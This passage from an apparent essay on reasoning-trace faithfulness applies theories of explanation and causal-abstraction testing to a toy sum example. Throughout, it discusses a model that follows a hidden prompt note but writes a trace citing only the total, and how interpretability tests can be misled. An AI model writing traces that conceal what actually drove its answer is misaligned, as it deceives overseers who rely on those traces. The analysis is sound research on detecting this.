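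One way to exclude such explanations is to require an explanation to cover all the circumstances that would have produced or prevented the effect. Franklin-Hall calls this exhaustivity. "Red" is now better than "scarlet rather than cyan", because it also covers crimson and green. But the pigeon might also have pecked if someone had given it food, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum. "The target was red, or the pigeon got food, or someone tickled it, or someone stimulated its cerebellum" therefore covers more circumstances than "red", but this catch-all cause gives us very little information about what happened.

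Real explanations face the same threat. An ecologist may explain a fall in the number of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes. Exhaustivity would replace the foxes with a list that also included floods, hunters, rabbit influenza and earthquakes. Franklin-Hall says explanations this abstract suffer from "explanatory hypoxia". Preferring causes that work across many background conditions would not help, because one can write the conditions for each cause into the list. She considers restricting causes to natural properties, or to properties that suit human interests, such as those people can manipulate. She is wary of the first option because philosophers would probably end up identifying natural properties by what scientists already cite.

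A catch-all would be especially harmful in a trace. In the sum example it would read, "Either the total was at least 80 or a note in the prompt told me to answer yes." That is true whenever the model answers yes. If it counted as the best explanation, the model could give it whether it had done the sum or copied the answer.

Woodward's revised version handles "scarlet rather than cyan", because "red" exhibits more of the dependence. To handle the catch-all, he distinguishes a variable from its values. A target cannot be both scarlet and crimson all over, so these are values of one variable, its colour. But a target can be red whether or not anyone tickles the pigeon. When every combination is possible, we should represent the factors as separate variables.

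An explanation that lists red targets and tickling as separate causes shows more of how the pigeon's pecking depends on them than one that merges them into a single factor. A blindfold would stop red targets from causing pecks but would not stop tickling from causing them, and the merged explanation can't convey this. Woodward accepts that a general account of when the pigeon pecks should mention tickling. But if a red target alone caused a particular peck, he thinks the effect of tickling is arguably irrelevant to explaining it.

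Blanchard develops this reply for single events, which are what a trace has to explain. He argues that covering more circumstances improves an explanation only when the extra circumstances exclude the ones it already covers. Moving from "scarlet rather than cyan" to "red" loses no information, because every intervention that turns the target cyan also makes it non-red. Moving from "red" to the catch-all does lose information. From "red" we can infer that changing the colour, and nothing else, would have prevented the peck. We can't infer this from the catch-all, because it leaves open that the pigeon pecked because someone tickled it.

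He adds a principle of specificity. If changing one factor would have changed the outcome, and changing certain separate factors would not, then an explanation that cites the first factor is better than one that cites "this factor or one of those". His other example is a rock that Suzy throws at a window at 3.8 metres per second, when any speed above 3 would have broken it. "Faster than 3 metres per second" explains the break better than either "3.8 metres per second" or "faster than 3 metres per second, or a bomb went off nearby".

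The sum example has the same structure as the window example. The sum can have only one total, so "at least 80" may cover all the totals in that range. Whether the prompt contains a note doesn't depend on the total, so "at least 80, or there was a note" merges two separate causes and directs the reader to one that was absent.

Blanchard's discussion also applies to the case where the total is 95 and the prompt contains the note, so that removing either cause alone changes nothing. Interventionists usually count a factor as a cause if it would have made a difference in some other suitable circumstance. The note would have made a difference if the total had been lower, and the total would have made a difference without the note. As Blanchard says, philosophers still disagree about which circumstances are suitable, but in a very similar case, where two people vote for a measure that needs only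 one vote, they agree that each vote is a cause. By the same reasoning, a trace should give both the total and the note as separate causes.

These replies are convincing for pigeons, because colours obviously exclude one another and tickling is obviously a different kind of cause. Inside a neural network, it is much less obvious which causes are values of one variable and which are separate variables. Suppose a network has one internal signal for totals in the eighties and another for totals in the nineties, and an experimenter can switch each on or off without affecting the other. By Woodward's test they are separate variables, even though no total can be in both ranges, so "The total is at least 80" would merge two causes. Whether a coarse description merges separate causes therefore depends on how the network works, and we can't tell from the words of the trace. Strevens's requirement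 of cohesion is another way to keep unlike causes apart.

### Whether the lowest level always wins

Brad Weslake has argued that interventionists can't justify preferring a coarse explanation. If explanations are better when they answer more questions about what would have happened had things been different, then fundamental physics must always give the best explanations, because it implies the answer to every such question. Applied to a language model, his argument would make a complete record of the network's operations a better explanation than any trace.

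Woodward agrees that the lower-level account leaves out no information about what would have happened, but replies that this holds in two very different situations. In one, the lower-level account itself shows that a few coarse factors capture everything relevant to the outcome, so we can safely use those factors instead. In the other, the fine details matter in ways that no short summary captures. The physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff call this second situation "model chaos" and remark that if nature were like that, we would have to model a bulldozer's quarks to model the bulldozer.

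A network could be in either situation. If an answer depended on thousands of small influences that no short description summarised, proportionality would not justify omitting them. A trace that left them out would be incomplete, even if there were a good excuse for the omission. Some cases fall in between. Woodward thinks that facts about the brain probably matter to much of human behaviour even when the psychological facts are held fixed, and that an explanation that includes both is then better than a purely psychological one.

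Weslake values abstract explanations because they apply to more possible systems. The ideal gas law, for example, would also hold in a world of Newtonian particles. Woodward doesn't see why this should count in the law's favour. The law would also hold in a world where little men pushed the molecules around in the right pattern, and that possibility explains nothing about real gases. The explanation depends instead on real gases having the general features from which the law follows. Similarly, "any total of at least 80 gets a yes" helps to explain an answer only if it is true of the network that gave it. The fact that other networks or people follow the same rule is no evidence that this one does.

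### The rule for traces

Woodward claims only that a coarse explanation is no worse than a fine one when the detail it omits is conditionally irrelevant. He does not defend the stronger claim that coarse explanations are always better, which the objections above refute. The weaker claim is enough for reasoning traces, because we want to know what a trace may omit, and omitting a detail can be permissible even if including it would do no harm.

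A trace may describe a cause coarsely if no change to the omitted details would have changed the answer, as long as the coarse description stayed true. The description must still be detailed enough for a reader to tell which changes to the cause would have changed the answer. It may group different values of one factor, such as different totals, but it may not merge separate factors or replace a cause with a later effect. The trace may include extra detail if it also makes clear which part mattered.

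For a real model, the rule will usually hold only approximately. A model may be slightly more likely to answer yes for a total of 95 than for 81. We can then use Woodward's weaker versions of conditional irrelevance, but we still have to decide how much remaining influence is too little to mention.

The rule also covers only what affected this particular answer. If the prompt contains no note, the trace need not mention that the model would have followed one. Leaving this out doesn't affect the explanation of why the model answered yes to 36 + 59, but a reader who wants to predict its answer to 36 + 39 when the prompt contains a note needs to know that the model follows notes.

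## Strevens's test: removing whatever the answer does not need

Woodward finds causes by asking what would have changed the outcome. Michael Strevens instead starts with everything that influenced the outcome and removes whatever the outcome did not need. In *Depth*, Strevens (2011) argues that a good explanation is the least detailed causal story that still necessitates the outcome, or at least makes it highly probable. He calls his account kairetic, from the Greek *kairos*, a decisive point.

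Strevens's account combines causal influence with difference-making. He takes causal influence from fundamental physics, where almost everything near an event influences it in some way. In *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, Hall (2012) recalls the example Strevens uses to show that influence alone is not enough to explain an event. Rasputin's assassins poisoned and shot him, but he died only when he drowned. The poison and bullets surely affected the details of his death, yet they don't explain why he died.

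The difference-making test selects the explanatory influences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it follows that most everyday causal claims are claims about explanation. For example, "Aspirin relieves headaches" describes what would remain if we applied the test to the physics of aspirin and headaches.

### From a full causal story to a kernel

The procedure starts with a set of true statements that causally entail the outcome, which means the deduction must mirror the process that produced the outcome. Logical entailment isn't enough, because we can also deduce causes from their effects. In the sum example, "the model answered yes" and "the prompt contained no note" together imply that the total was at least 80, but this deduction goes from effect to cause.

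Hall quotes Strevens's more exact definition. For two events c and e, described in full physical detail, a causal law has roughly this form:

If c has property P, and background conditions Z hold, then e has property Q.

A deduction is a causal entailment if it gets from c to e by applying such a law or a chain of them. A less detailed statement causally entails an outcome if every way of filling in its details causally entails some way of filling in the details of the outcome. For example, many internal states of a network could count as "the band is 80–89 or higher". That statement causally entails a yes only if the network's operations lead from each of those states to some state that counts as answering yes.

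Next, we make the story more abstract. We delete any statement that isn't needed to entail the outcome, and then replace the remaining statements with weaker ones that follow from them, as long as the story still entails the outcome.

According to a review of Strevens's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, three aims determine where to stop removing detail. The first is generality, which means that the story would be true of many possible systems. The second is accuracy, which means that its conclusion stays close to what actually happened. The third is cohesion, which means that the detailed processes it covers are neighbours in a space of possible causal processes. Strevens's partial test for cohesion is to draw each process as a path through the space of physical states and see whether the paths form a single bundle without gaps. The story that best balances the three aims is an explanatory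 kernel, and every factor in it is a difference-maker.

The reviewers object that Strevens gives no way to measure the three aims or weigh them against each other. They also suspect that his account could undermine itself. Woodward's theory is simpler, and they think it fits the explanations people give at least almost as well. Anyone willing to trade a little accuracy for generality might therefore have to prefer Woodward's theory.

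### The procedure on the sum example

Suppose the model answers yes to "Is 36 + 59 at least 80?" and the prompt contains no note. A full causal story would list every operation in the network, but four statements are enough to show the procedure:

1. The model computed the band as 90–99.
2. The model computed the final digit as 5.
3. The prompt contained no note.
4. Whenever the band is 80–89 or higher, the model answers yes.

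We can delete the digit, because the other statements still entail the yes. We can also delete the statement that there is no note, since this model gives a yes for a high enough band with or without one. The band and the rule have to stay, but we can weaken "90–99" to "80–89 or higher", meaning a total of at least 80. The table compares this description with some alternatives.

| Description of the cause | Does it entail the "yes", given the model's rules? | Is it cohesive? | Verdict |
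|---|---|---|---|
| The total is 95 | yes | yes | too detailed |
| The total is in the nineties | yes | yes | too detailed |
| The total is at least 80 | yes | yes | belongs in the kernel |
| The total is at least 70 | no | yes | too weak |
| The total is at least 80, or a note says yes | yes | no | lumps unlike processes together |

Strevens's cohesion requirement rules out the catch-all in the last row because doing the sum and following a note are very different processes. He rules out "a rock or a sonic boom broke the window" for the same reason. Without the requirement, the test would select the catch-all, since it follows from the fact that the total is in the nineties, entails the answer "yes", and is more general than "at least 80".

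Hall points out that cohesion has to apply to whole processes, not just their beginnings. A projectile launched at a window slightly harder than before might break the sound barrier, so that the boom shatters the glass before the projectile reaches it. The process is then quite different even though the launch is nearly the same. Similarly, adding a short note to a prompt changes only a few tokens but may make the model reach its answer by a different route.

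Cohesion also helps with the network with separate internal signals for totals in the eighties and nineties, which Woodward's test treats as two causes. Strevens would ask whether the two signals lead to the answer in similar ways. If they do, "the total is at least 80" can cover both.

The procedure does not determine how far back the explanation should begin. "The check came out positive" also causally entails the answer "yes", so it could form a kernel by itself. Potochnik reports in *Explanation and Understanding* that Strevens considers any such explanation complete. He calls tracing the causes as far back as possible "a kind of ideal", but doesn't think full understanding requires it. A rule for reasoning traces would also have to require that the explanation begin with the prompt. The kernel would then include the fact that the prompt gave two numbers adding up to at least 80.

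### What is enough and what would make a difference

Strevens and Woodward often agree about what is irrelevant, but for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Wesley Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not get pregnant. On Woodward's account the pills are irrelevant because stopping them would change nothing, while Strevens's account lets us delete them from the explanation because the fact that he is male already entails the outcome.

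They differ about what an explanation must make explicit. "The total is at least 80, and every such total gets a yes" entails the answer, but it doesn't establish what would happen with a total of 79. If we knew that this description was a kernel, we could infer that 79 would not have been enough, because otherwise we would have weakened the description further. The reader of a trace has no guarantee that it is a kernel, so to satisfy Woodward, the trace should make clear that a lower total would have produced a no.

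Woodward tolerates the exact total, but Strevens does not count it as part of the explanation. Strevens's method has an advantage when two causes are each sufficient, such as a total of 95 and a note, because it can build a separate kernel around each.

Accuracy will often have to be approximate. A language model usually picks its tokens by chance, so the causes may only make a yes very likely. Strevens allows for this, and he also allows an explanation to leave out small influences. In Potochnik's description of his Mars example, the pull of the other planets makes a difference to the planet's exact orbit, but Strevens would omit it to get a more general explanation. He holds that the omitted factors then "literally make no contribution to our understanding". Potochnik finds this implausible, since someone studying small irregularities in the orbit would want to know about those factors.

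### Black boxes

A trace that gives the right total may leave out how the model found it. The model could carry digits as children do at school, combine the results of two separate paths, or recall a memorised sum. A description loose enough to cover all of these is probably not cohesive. Strictly applied, the kairetic account therefore requires a trace to include some information about the method of addition, a question that proportionality left open.

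Strevens allows for less detailed explanations through frameworks. A framework is a set of facts that an explanation takes as given. In Potochnik's illustration, someone takes poison and an antidote, and survives. The poison didn't help him survive, but if we ask why he survived given that he took it, the poison becomes part of the framework and the antidote becomes a difference-maker.

A framework may also include a black box, a part of the system that turns certain inputs into certain outputs by a process the explanation does not describe. That process doesn't have to be cohesive. A trace could therefore presuppose that the model has some way of adding and report only that the total was at least 80. Strevens accepts such explanations but considers them inferior to standalone ones, which also explain the process inside the box.

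Frameworks are also useful for handling absences. If the sum is 36 + 39 and the model answers no, the absence of a note belongs in the kernel, because the model would have answered yes if there had been one. Few readers would want every trace to list the notes the prompt did not contain, so a framework can presuppose that the prompt contained only the question.

### Falsehoods that do no harm

Strevens also thinks that a good explanation can contain false statements, as long as they concern factors that made no difference. The standard explanation of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas, assumes that molecules are infinitely small and never collide. Real molecules do collide, but on Strevens's view the collisions make no difference to whether the gas obeys the law, so the false assumption does no harm. It can even help by highlighting that collisions are irrelevant.

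This suggests an exception to the rule that any false statement about the causes of an answer is a fault. A trace might read "Call the total 90, which is at least 80, so yes" when the model actually computed the final digit as 5. The digit made no difference to the answer, and readers can tell from the word "call" that the figure isn't meant literally.

Without such a warning, a reader can't distinguish a useful simplification from a mistake. Strevens, in *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, notes that scientists have the same problem and solve it by convention. Where possible, they set the irrelevant factor to zero or infinity, as when they calculate the path of a cannonball with no air resistance. Reasoning traces have no such convention, so a false line about carrying a 1 looks exactly like a literal report and is harder to excuse as an idealization.

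According to *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, the usual defence of idealizations is to show, typically one distortion at a time, that each concerns only irrelevant features. This is easy for the final digit in the sum example, but it may be much harder in a real network, where the same numbers can take part in several computations at once.

### Hall's objection about backup causes

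Hall argues that causal entailment can't distinguish a real cause from an unused backup. In his example, neuron C fires and makes D fire, which makes E fire. Neuron A fires at the same time as C and would have made E fire through B, but C blocks B. So C causes E to fire, and A is only a backup.

Now suppose A also affects the colour in which E fires, green if A has fired and red if it hasn't. A then causally influences E, though not whether E fires. We can deduce that E fires from the fact that A fired, the wiring, the laws of the neurons and the absence of outside interference. If we drop the statement about A, we can't. Hall finds nothing in Strevens's definition that stops this deduction from being a causal entailment, so A appears to count as a difference-maker.

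The same thing could happen in a language model. Suppose a model first looks for a note and, if it finds one, prevents its own addition from affecting whether it says yes. The prompt contains a note and the total is 95. The note produces the yes, but the total and the model's wiring also entail a yes, because the total would have produced one had the note been missing. If the total slightly affects how the model words its reply, the total has some causal influence too. "The total is at least 80, so yes" might then pass the test, even though the model said yes because of the note.

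Strevens can reply that the deduction from the total is not cohesive, because it covers two different processes, one in which the note produces the answer and one in which the total does. The reply is plausible for this model, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case. Billy and Suzy throw similar rocks along similar paths, and Billy's breaks the bottle just before Suzy's arrives. To avoid counting Suzy's throw as a cause, Strevens has to treat the two throws as unlike processes. Yet he treats aircraft wings that differ in material and flexibility as sufficiently alike. The encyclopedia calls for a more principled basis for these judgments, without claiming that they are wrong.

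Strevens hopes that physics can provide that basis, a hope Hall calls "hopelessly optimistic". Hall would group causal processes in whatever way best organises our knowledge of them. He illustrates this with a number sequence that begins 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 2, 5. The sequence looks arbitrary, but if we write it in rows of four, the columns are the odd numbers, the powers of two, the Fibonacci numbers and the primes. We then understand the sequence better without learning any new entries.

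Hall suggests that, in the same way, processes are alike if grouping them gives us informative generalisations that apply widely. The chain from C to E resembles many other cases of one neuron making another fire, and that may be why C explains E while A does not. This would solve the problem of backups, but Hall admits that we still need a theory of what makes one way of organising causal knowledge better than another.

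### Potochnik's objection about unlike processes

Potochnik thinks Strevens is wrong to prefer standalone explanations. Biologists use the Lotka–Volterra equations to explain how predator and prey populations rise and fall together. Lions hunting zebras and spiders catching flies are physically very different, so an explanation that covers both is not cohesive. Strevens can allow such an explanation within a framework that presupposes predation, but he must rank it below an account of how the particular animals hunt. Potochnik sees no sign that biologists share this preference. They freely use terms such as "fitness", "gene" and "camouflage", which apply to physically very different things.

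She would keep Strevens's frameworks but count explanations that use them as fully adequate, and often as the best available. Strevens required cohesion mainly to exclude catch-all causes, and she thinks frameworks can do that too, because they determine which influences belong in the explanation and which stay in the background. Strevens admits that he can't see how to formulate a requirement that excludes catch-all causes and still allows black boxes in a standalone explanation.

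One could reply that scientists ought to prefer cohesive explanations even if they often don't. Strevens can't easily say this because he describes his project as purely descriptive, although the reviewers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suspect that he is really telling us how we ought to explain things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers him more support. If very different processes all produce the same pattern, we naturally want to know why, and an explanation that cites only the pattern is incomplete. But the further explanation need not appeal to similarities in fundamental physics. Magnets and fluids behave alike near certain critical temperatures, and physicists explain this by showing that most of their physical differences don't matter.

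Potochnik's objection is less damaging for reasoning traces, because a trace explains one answer from one network, so it doesn't matter if other networks add differently. But a single network might recall small sums from memory and calculate larger ones, and a trace that read only "I added the numbers" would hide the difference. Her proposal is riskier for traces than for biology. She lets the interests of whoever wants the explanation determine what goes into the framework. If the model chose the framework, it could treat the note as background and mention only the total.

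### What would take the place of physics in a network

For judging traces, the network's arithmetic is a better lowest level than the physics of the computer chip, because the arithmetic determines the probability of each token whatever the hardware. Different chips can carry out the same multiplication with different circuits, so if we started from the physics, even "the model multiplied two numbers" might lump unlike processes together. Strevens's chapter in *Levels of Explanation*, edited by Robertson and Wilson (2024), gives some support for this choice. He writes that "high" and "low" are relative, so the position of one animal is a low-level fact in ecology but not in statistical physics.

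We could then represent each run of the network as a path through its hidden states, layer by layer, and apply Strevens's test for gaps. But prompts consist of separate tokens, and computers store numbers with limited precision, so strictly speaking there are gaps everywhere. We would have to decide how close two paths must be to count as neighbours, and the kairetic account doesn't include a measure of distance.

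It is also possible that no simple description would entail the answer. The same chapter discusses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. One small pattern, the glider, moves steadily across the grid and is easy to describe. Another, the R-pentomino, takes 1,103 steps to settle into a stable state. Changing a single cell can alter everything that follows, so knowing all the rules does not guarantee that we can leave out the details. In a gas, by contrast, the effects of individual collisions almost always cancel out. Researchers would have to test which of these cases a network's computation resembles, and the result might vary from one question to the next.

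Someone would also have to judge whether a trace's description was cohesive. People can often tell that two processes are unlike without knowing the physics, as with lions and spiders, but readers of a trace don't see the processes. Researchers with access to the network could find out by intervening on the band and the note, so in practice anyone applying Strevens's test to a network would probably need Woodward's methods.

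## Causal abstraction: the trace as a simplified model of the network

Interpretability researchers use interventions to test whole descriptions of a network's computation. They write the description as a small causal model, match its variables to parts of the network, make corresponding changes to both, and compare the outputs. If the outputs always agree, the small model is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, call such a model "a faithful interpretation" of the network. By this standard, a reasoning trace is faithful if the process it describes is a causal abstraction of the computation behind the answer, and the trace may omit whatever the abstraction omits.

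A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and rules that set each variable's value based on the others. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its internal numbers and whose rules are arithmetic. Below, "the network" means the language model, and "the high-level model" means the simple description that researchers compare with it.

### How the two models must match

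*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives the standard definition. It starts with a state map τ, which translates each detailed state of the network into a state of the high-level model. In the sum example, τ might translate the many numbers on the band path into the single value "90–99".

The state map τ also determines which interventions on the network match which high-level interventions. An intervention on the network fixes some of its numbers. It matches a high-level intervention if τ maps the network states that remain possible onto exactly the high-level states that remain possible. Overwriting the whole band path with the numbers it has for totals in the thirties therefore matches setting the high-level band to 30–39, but overwriting only one number on that path may not match any high-level intervention.

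Beckers and Halpern illustrate this with an election. Ninety-nine people, in three groups of 33, vote on a proposition after a campaign airs advertisements. The high-level model includes only each group's vote total and the winner. Airing an advertisement is an intervention in both models, but changing one person's vote has no obvious high-level counterpart, because the high-level model contains no individual voters.

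If i is an intervention on the network and ω(i) is its high-level counterpart, the high-level model is an abstraction only if

τ(the network's state after i) = the high-level model's state after ω(i).

We can intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate the intervention and then apply it to the high-level model. Both methods must give the same result. Every high-level state must also correspond to some state of the network, so that the high-level model doesn't include possibilities the network lacks.

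An earlier definition by Rubenstein and colleagues let researchers choose ω separately from τ, which Beckers and Halpern show is too permissive. Suppose X₁ causes X₂ in one model, while the two are unconnected in another. Pairing "set X₁" in the first model with "set X₁ and X₂ to the same value" in the second would make each model count as a transformation of the other. A trace could then qualify as a simplified model of the network even if it showed one step leading to the next when the steps were independent.

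In a constructive abstraction, the version most useful for networks, we sort the network's variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a group to ignore. Every high-level intervention must have a counterpart in the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that any such abstraction can be built from three operations. We can ignore variables, such as the final digit. We can merge variables, as when we treat all the numbers on the band path as one quantity. And we can merge values, as when we treat 80–89, 90–99 and every higher band as "at least 80".

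Geiger and colleagues connect merging values with proportionality. Beckers and Halpern similarly warn against merging three variables into their sum if two settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. Their requirement is essentially Woodward's conditional irrelevance applied to a whole causal model.

### Swapping internal states

To set the network's band to 30–39, an experimenter needs to know which internal numbers represent that band. The experimenter can get these numbers from the network itself with an interchange intervention, which means running the network on one prompt (the source), recording part of its internal state, and copying that part into a run on a different prompt (the base).

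Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, then adds z. To test this, we run the network on a base input of 1, 2, 3, but replace the values in the part that supposedly holds x + y with those from a run on a source input of 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An output of 12 is one piece of evidence for the hypothesis, but to establish the abstraction, the network and the simpler model must agree for every pair of base and source inputs.

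In the sum example, the base is 36 + 59 and the source is 12 + 21, and neither prompt contains a note. The high-level model has one variable, the total, which we match to the band path alone. We copy the band from the source into the base run, so the network has the band 30–39 from 12 + 21 and the digit 5 from 36 + 59.

If the question is whether the total is at least 80, the network outputs no, and the high-level model predicts no too, because we changed its total from 95 to 33. If the question is "What is 36 + 59?", the network combines the band and digit into 35, but the high-level model still predicts 33. The description therefore can't leave out the digit for this second question. We could add the digit as a second variable, so that the model correctly predicts 35. Or we could keep one variable but match it to both paths. Copying both paths would then make the network output 33 too.

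Researchers summarise many such swaps with interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps on which both models give the same output ÷ all swaps tried

The one-variable model scores 100 per cent on the yes-or-no question. On the exact total, it is right only when the base and source totals end in the same digit, which happens 10 per cent of the time if all ten digits are equally common.

Correct answers on ordinary inputs do not guarantee a high score. Geiger and colleagues built a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both its inputs are true, and it is right for all four possible pairs of inputs. The high-level model stores each input in its own variable. But each of the network's two hidden numbers also contains a little of the other input, so 6 of the 32 possible swaps give the wrong output, and the accuracy is 81.25 per cent. The story about carrying a 1 can likewise predict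 every sum correctly and still misdescribe how the network adds.

A middling score can be weak evidence that a match is correct. Suppose someone wrongly matches "the total is at least 80" to the digit path. Copying in a digit from the source prompt never changes the network's yes or no, but the high-level model predicts the source's answer. If the correct answer is yes for half of all prompts, the network and the high-level model will still agree half the time.

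*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) nevertheless argues that approximate abstraction is faithful enough for "genuine explanation", and the accuracy measures how close the approximation is. The general definition in Geiger and colleagues' 2023 paper includes a cut-off but doesn't set its value, so anyone judging a trace would have to choose one.

### Which swaps to try

Whether the one-variable model passes the test depends on which prompts we choose. Suppose the base prompt asks whether 36 + 59 is at least 80 and contains the note, while the source is again 12 + 21 without a note. When we copy in the source's band, the network still answers yes because the note is enough, but the one-variable model predicts no. To fix the model, we have to add the note as a second variable and let either a high enough total or a note produce a yes. The test therefore detects the note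 even when the total would have been enough, whereas changing one factor at a time would find no cause in this case.

But if none of the test prompts contains a note, the one-variable model passes perfectly. The definition doesn't specify which prompts to include, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory doesn't specify which interventions to evaluate. If we include prompts with notes, the high-level model needs a variable for notes even when a particular prompt contains none. This raises the same problem about absences as Strevens's account.

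Averaging can also hide rare but important causes. If only 1 per cent of base prompts contain a note, the one-variable model still scores at least 99 per cent, although it omits the cause most readers would want to know. Beckers and colleagues (2019) proposed judging an approximate abstraction by its largest error instead. The one-variable model fails by that measure, but so would almost any simple description of a real network.

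*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers a way to calculate statistical bounds for such scores. Researchers typically try a few thousand swaps and report one number. They may also check the results as they come in, stop when the score looks good, or look for failures, and ordinary confidence intervals do not account for this. Under Asiaee's method, they must declare in advance which prompts and interventions the claim covers, but the bounds remain valid however often they check the results. They can also test likely failures more often, as long as they give those cases less weight in the average.

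If the number of swaps is fixed beforehand, Asiaee's simplest formula requires about 740 to estimate the accuracy to within 5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, and about 18,400 for 1 point. Methods that account for how much the results vary can need far fewer. In one experiment, Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each retained unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, the simplified network agreed with the original 99 per cent of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify an accuracy of at least 90 per cent, compared with 1,141 for the simplest method.

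When the chance of swapping each unit rose to 50 per cent, agreement fell to 69 per cent. The two figures measure agreement at different swap rates, so neither is the network's "true" fidelity. Likewise, calling a trace "95 per cent faithful" would mean nothing without a description of the prompts and swaps. Asiaee says explicitly that the method certifies the estimate, but not that the chosen abstraction captures the causal structure of interest.

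### Too many descriptions pass

Even a perfect score does not determine which level of detail to use. The table shows how several high-level models perform on the sum example, assuming that no prompt contains a note and that we match variables to the paths in the obvious way.

| High-level model | "Is 36 + 59 at least 80?" | "What is 36 + 59?" |
|---|---|---|
| Every number in the network | passes | passes |
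| Band and digit | passes | passes |
| Band alone | passes | fails |
| Whether the total is at least 80 | passes | fails |
| Schoolbook addition with carrying | fails | fails |
| Only the question and the answer | passes | passes |

The network is trivially an abstraction of itself. At the other extreme is a model with only two variables, the question and the answer. This model counts as an abstraction if it gives the same answers as the network, and Geiger and colleagues treat purely behavioural tests as abstractions of this kind. A complete log of the computation would therefore count as an abstraction, and so would a trace that only restated the question and gave the answer.

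Causal abstraction is therefore a useful test of whether an omission distorts the rest of the description, but it doesn't show whether the trace should have included more. Proportionality would favour "the total is at least 80" for the yes-or-no question, but it isn't part of the test. Beckers and Halpern say that which differences are inessential is "to some extent in the eye of the beholder" and may depend on the application.

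The descriptions that pass may also differ in more than their level of detail. Méloux and colleagues found that researchers can align many different algorithms with the same network, according to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025). That paper proves a much stronger result, which also threatens the test's ability to detect misstatements.

### When the map does the work

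So far, each path in the sum example has had its own part of the network. Real networks often spread one quantity over many internal numbers, each of which also helps to represent other quantities. With the method in Geiger and colleagues' 2023 paper, researchers therefore apply a reversible map to a layer, swap part of the result, and then undo the map. In a simple case, two hidden numbers represent two inputs on axes tilted by 20 degrees, and rotating the axes back separates the inputs.

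Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens without the restriction. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves it, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- The internal state at each layer determines which input produced it.
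- Every possible output can be produced from some state of each layer.
- The network has enough room to match the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the correct answers.

The abstraction here covers only swaps of values that some input produces, which is how researchers normally run the test.

The sum example suggests why the result holds. Suppose a layer still contains enough information to recover both numbers. A sufficiently complicated map could compute the carry from them, 1 for 36 + 59 and 0 for 12 + 21. If we replace the 1 with the 0, schoolbook addition gives 85 for the first sum. The map can then translate the altered description back into an internal state that makes the network output 85. The test would confirm that the network carries, even though only the map had computed the carry.

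Sutter and colleagues argue that their assumptions are reasonable. They prove that the second assumption almost certainly holds for untrained transformers, the usual kind of language model, if we ignore numerical rounding. They accept that the third may fail in theory, but cite evidence that language models can produce nearly all outputs in practice.

Their experiments show that computers can learn such maps. In one task, a small network receives four items and must decide whether the first two and the last two are either both matching pairs or both mismatched pairs. With linear maps, the accuracy for the natural algorithms dropped sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the network had finished with the intermediate steps by then. With more powerful maps, this drop disappeared. The most complex map reached over 80 per cent accuracy even for an untrained network with random parameters.

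The other main task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm identifies the second-to-last name and outputs the other one. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet the complex maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size, and less accurately with the small trained models. An untrained model isn't following the algorithm in any useful sense, so these scores must come largely from the map.

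The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and Sutter and colleagues compare finding such a map to extreme overfitting, since the map may need complete information about the network. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it failed. This failure is encouraging, because a map that identifies a real step in the computation should work for new names too. But their maps did generalise to new examples similar to the training examples, so an ordinary test on unseen data may not be enough to rule out overfitted maps.

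Another reply is to allow only linear maps. For the largest Pythia model, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, as one would hope. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't justify the restriction formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself, and there is evidence that networks represent some information non-linearly. Researchers could instead report how complex a map they needed for a given accuracy. An earlier debate about probes, which are small models trained to extract information from a network, produced similar proposals but no agreed way to weigh accuracy against complexity.

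For traces, a sensible precaution would be to choose a simple kind of map in advance, test it on numbers or names that were not used to fit it, and repeat the procedure on an untrained network. If the claim that the network carries digits scores equally well on the untrained network, the score is no evidence that the trained network carries them.

### From prose to a causal model

All of this assumes that someone has already written down the high-level model. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), for instance, first proposes a causal model of how a language model keeps track of characters' beliefs, then looks for the causal model's variables in the network. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate such variables, also starts from a hypothesised causal model. A reasoning trace is prose, and it doesn't specify a causal model nearly as precisely.

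To test the trace "The total is in the nineties, so it is at least 80," we have to decide what its variables are. They could be the total's band and the result of the check, or the check could be part of the rule for the answer. We also need to know what would have happened with other values. The words "so it is at least 80" suggest that a total in the seventies would have led to a no, but "I added the numbers and got 95, so yes" doesn't state the rule, so the reader has to supply it. A vague trace could therefore become a causal model that passes or one that fails, depending on how generously we read it.

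Then we have to find the step in the network. In the sum example, the model works out the band separately from its trace, so we should look at the band path to see whether the trace is an accurate report. We could also look at the internal state when the model writes "nineties", which would show whether the model relies on its own text.

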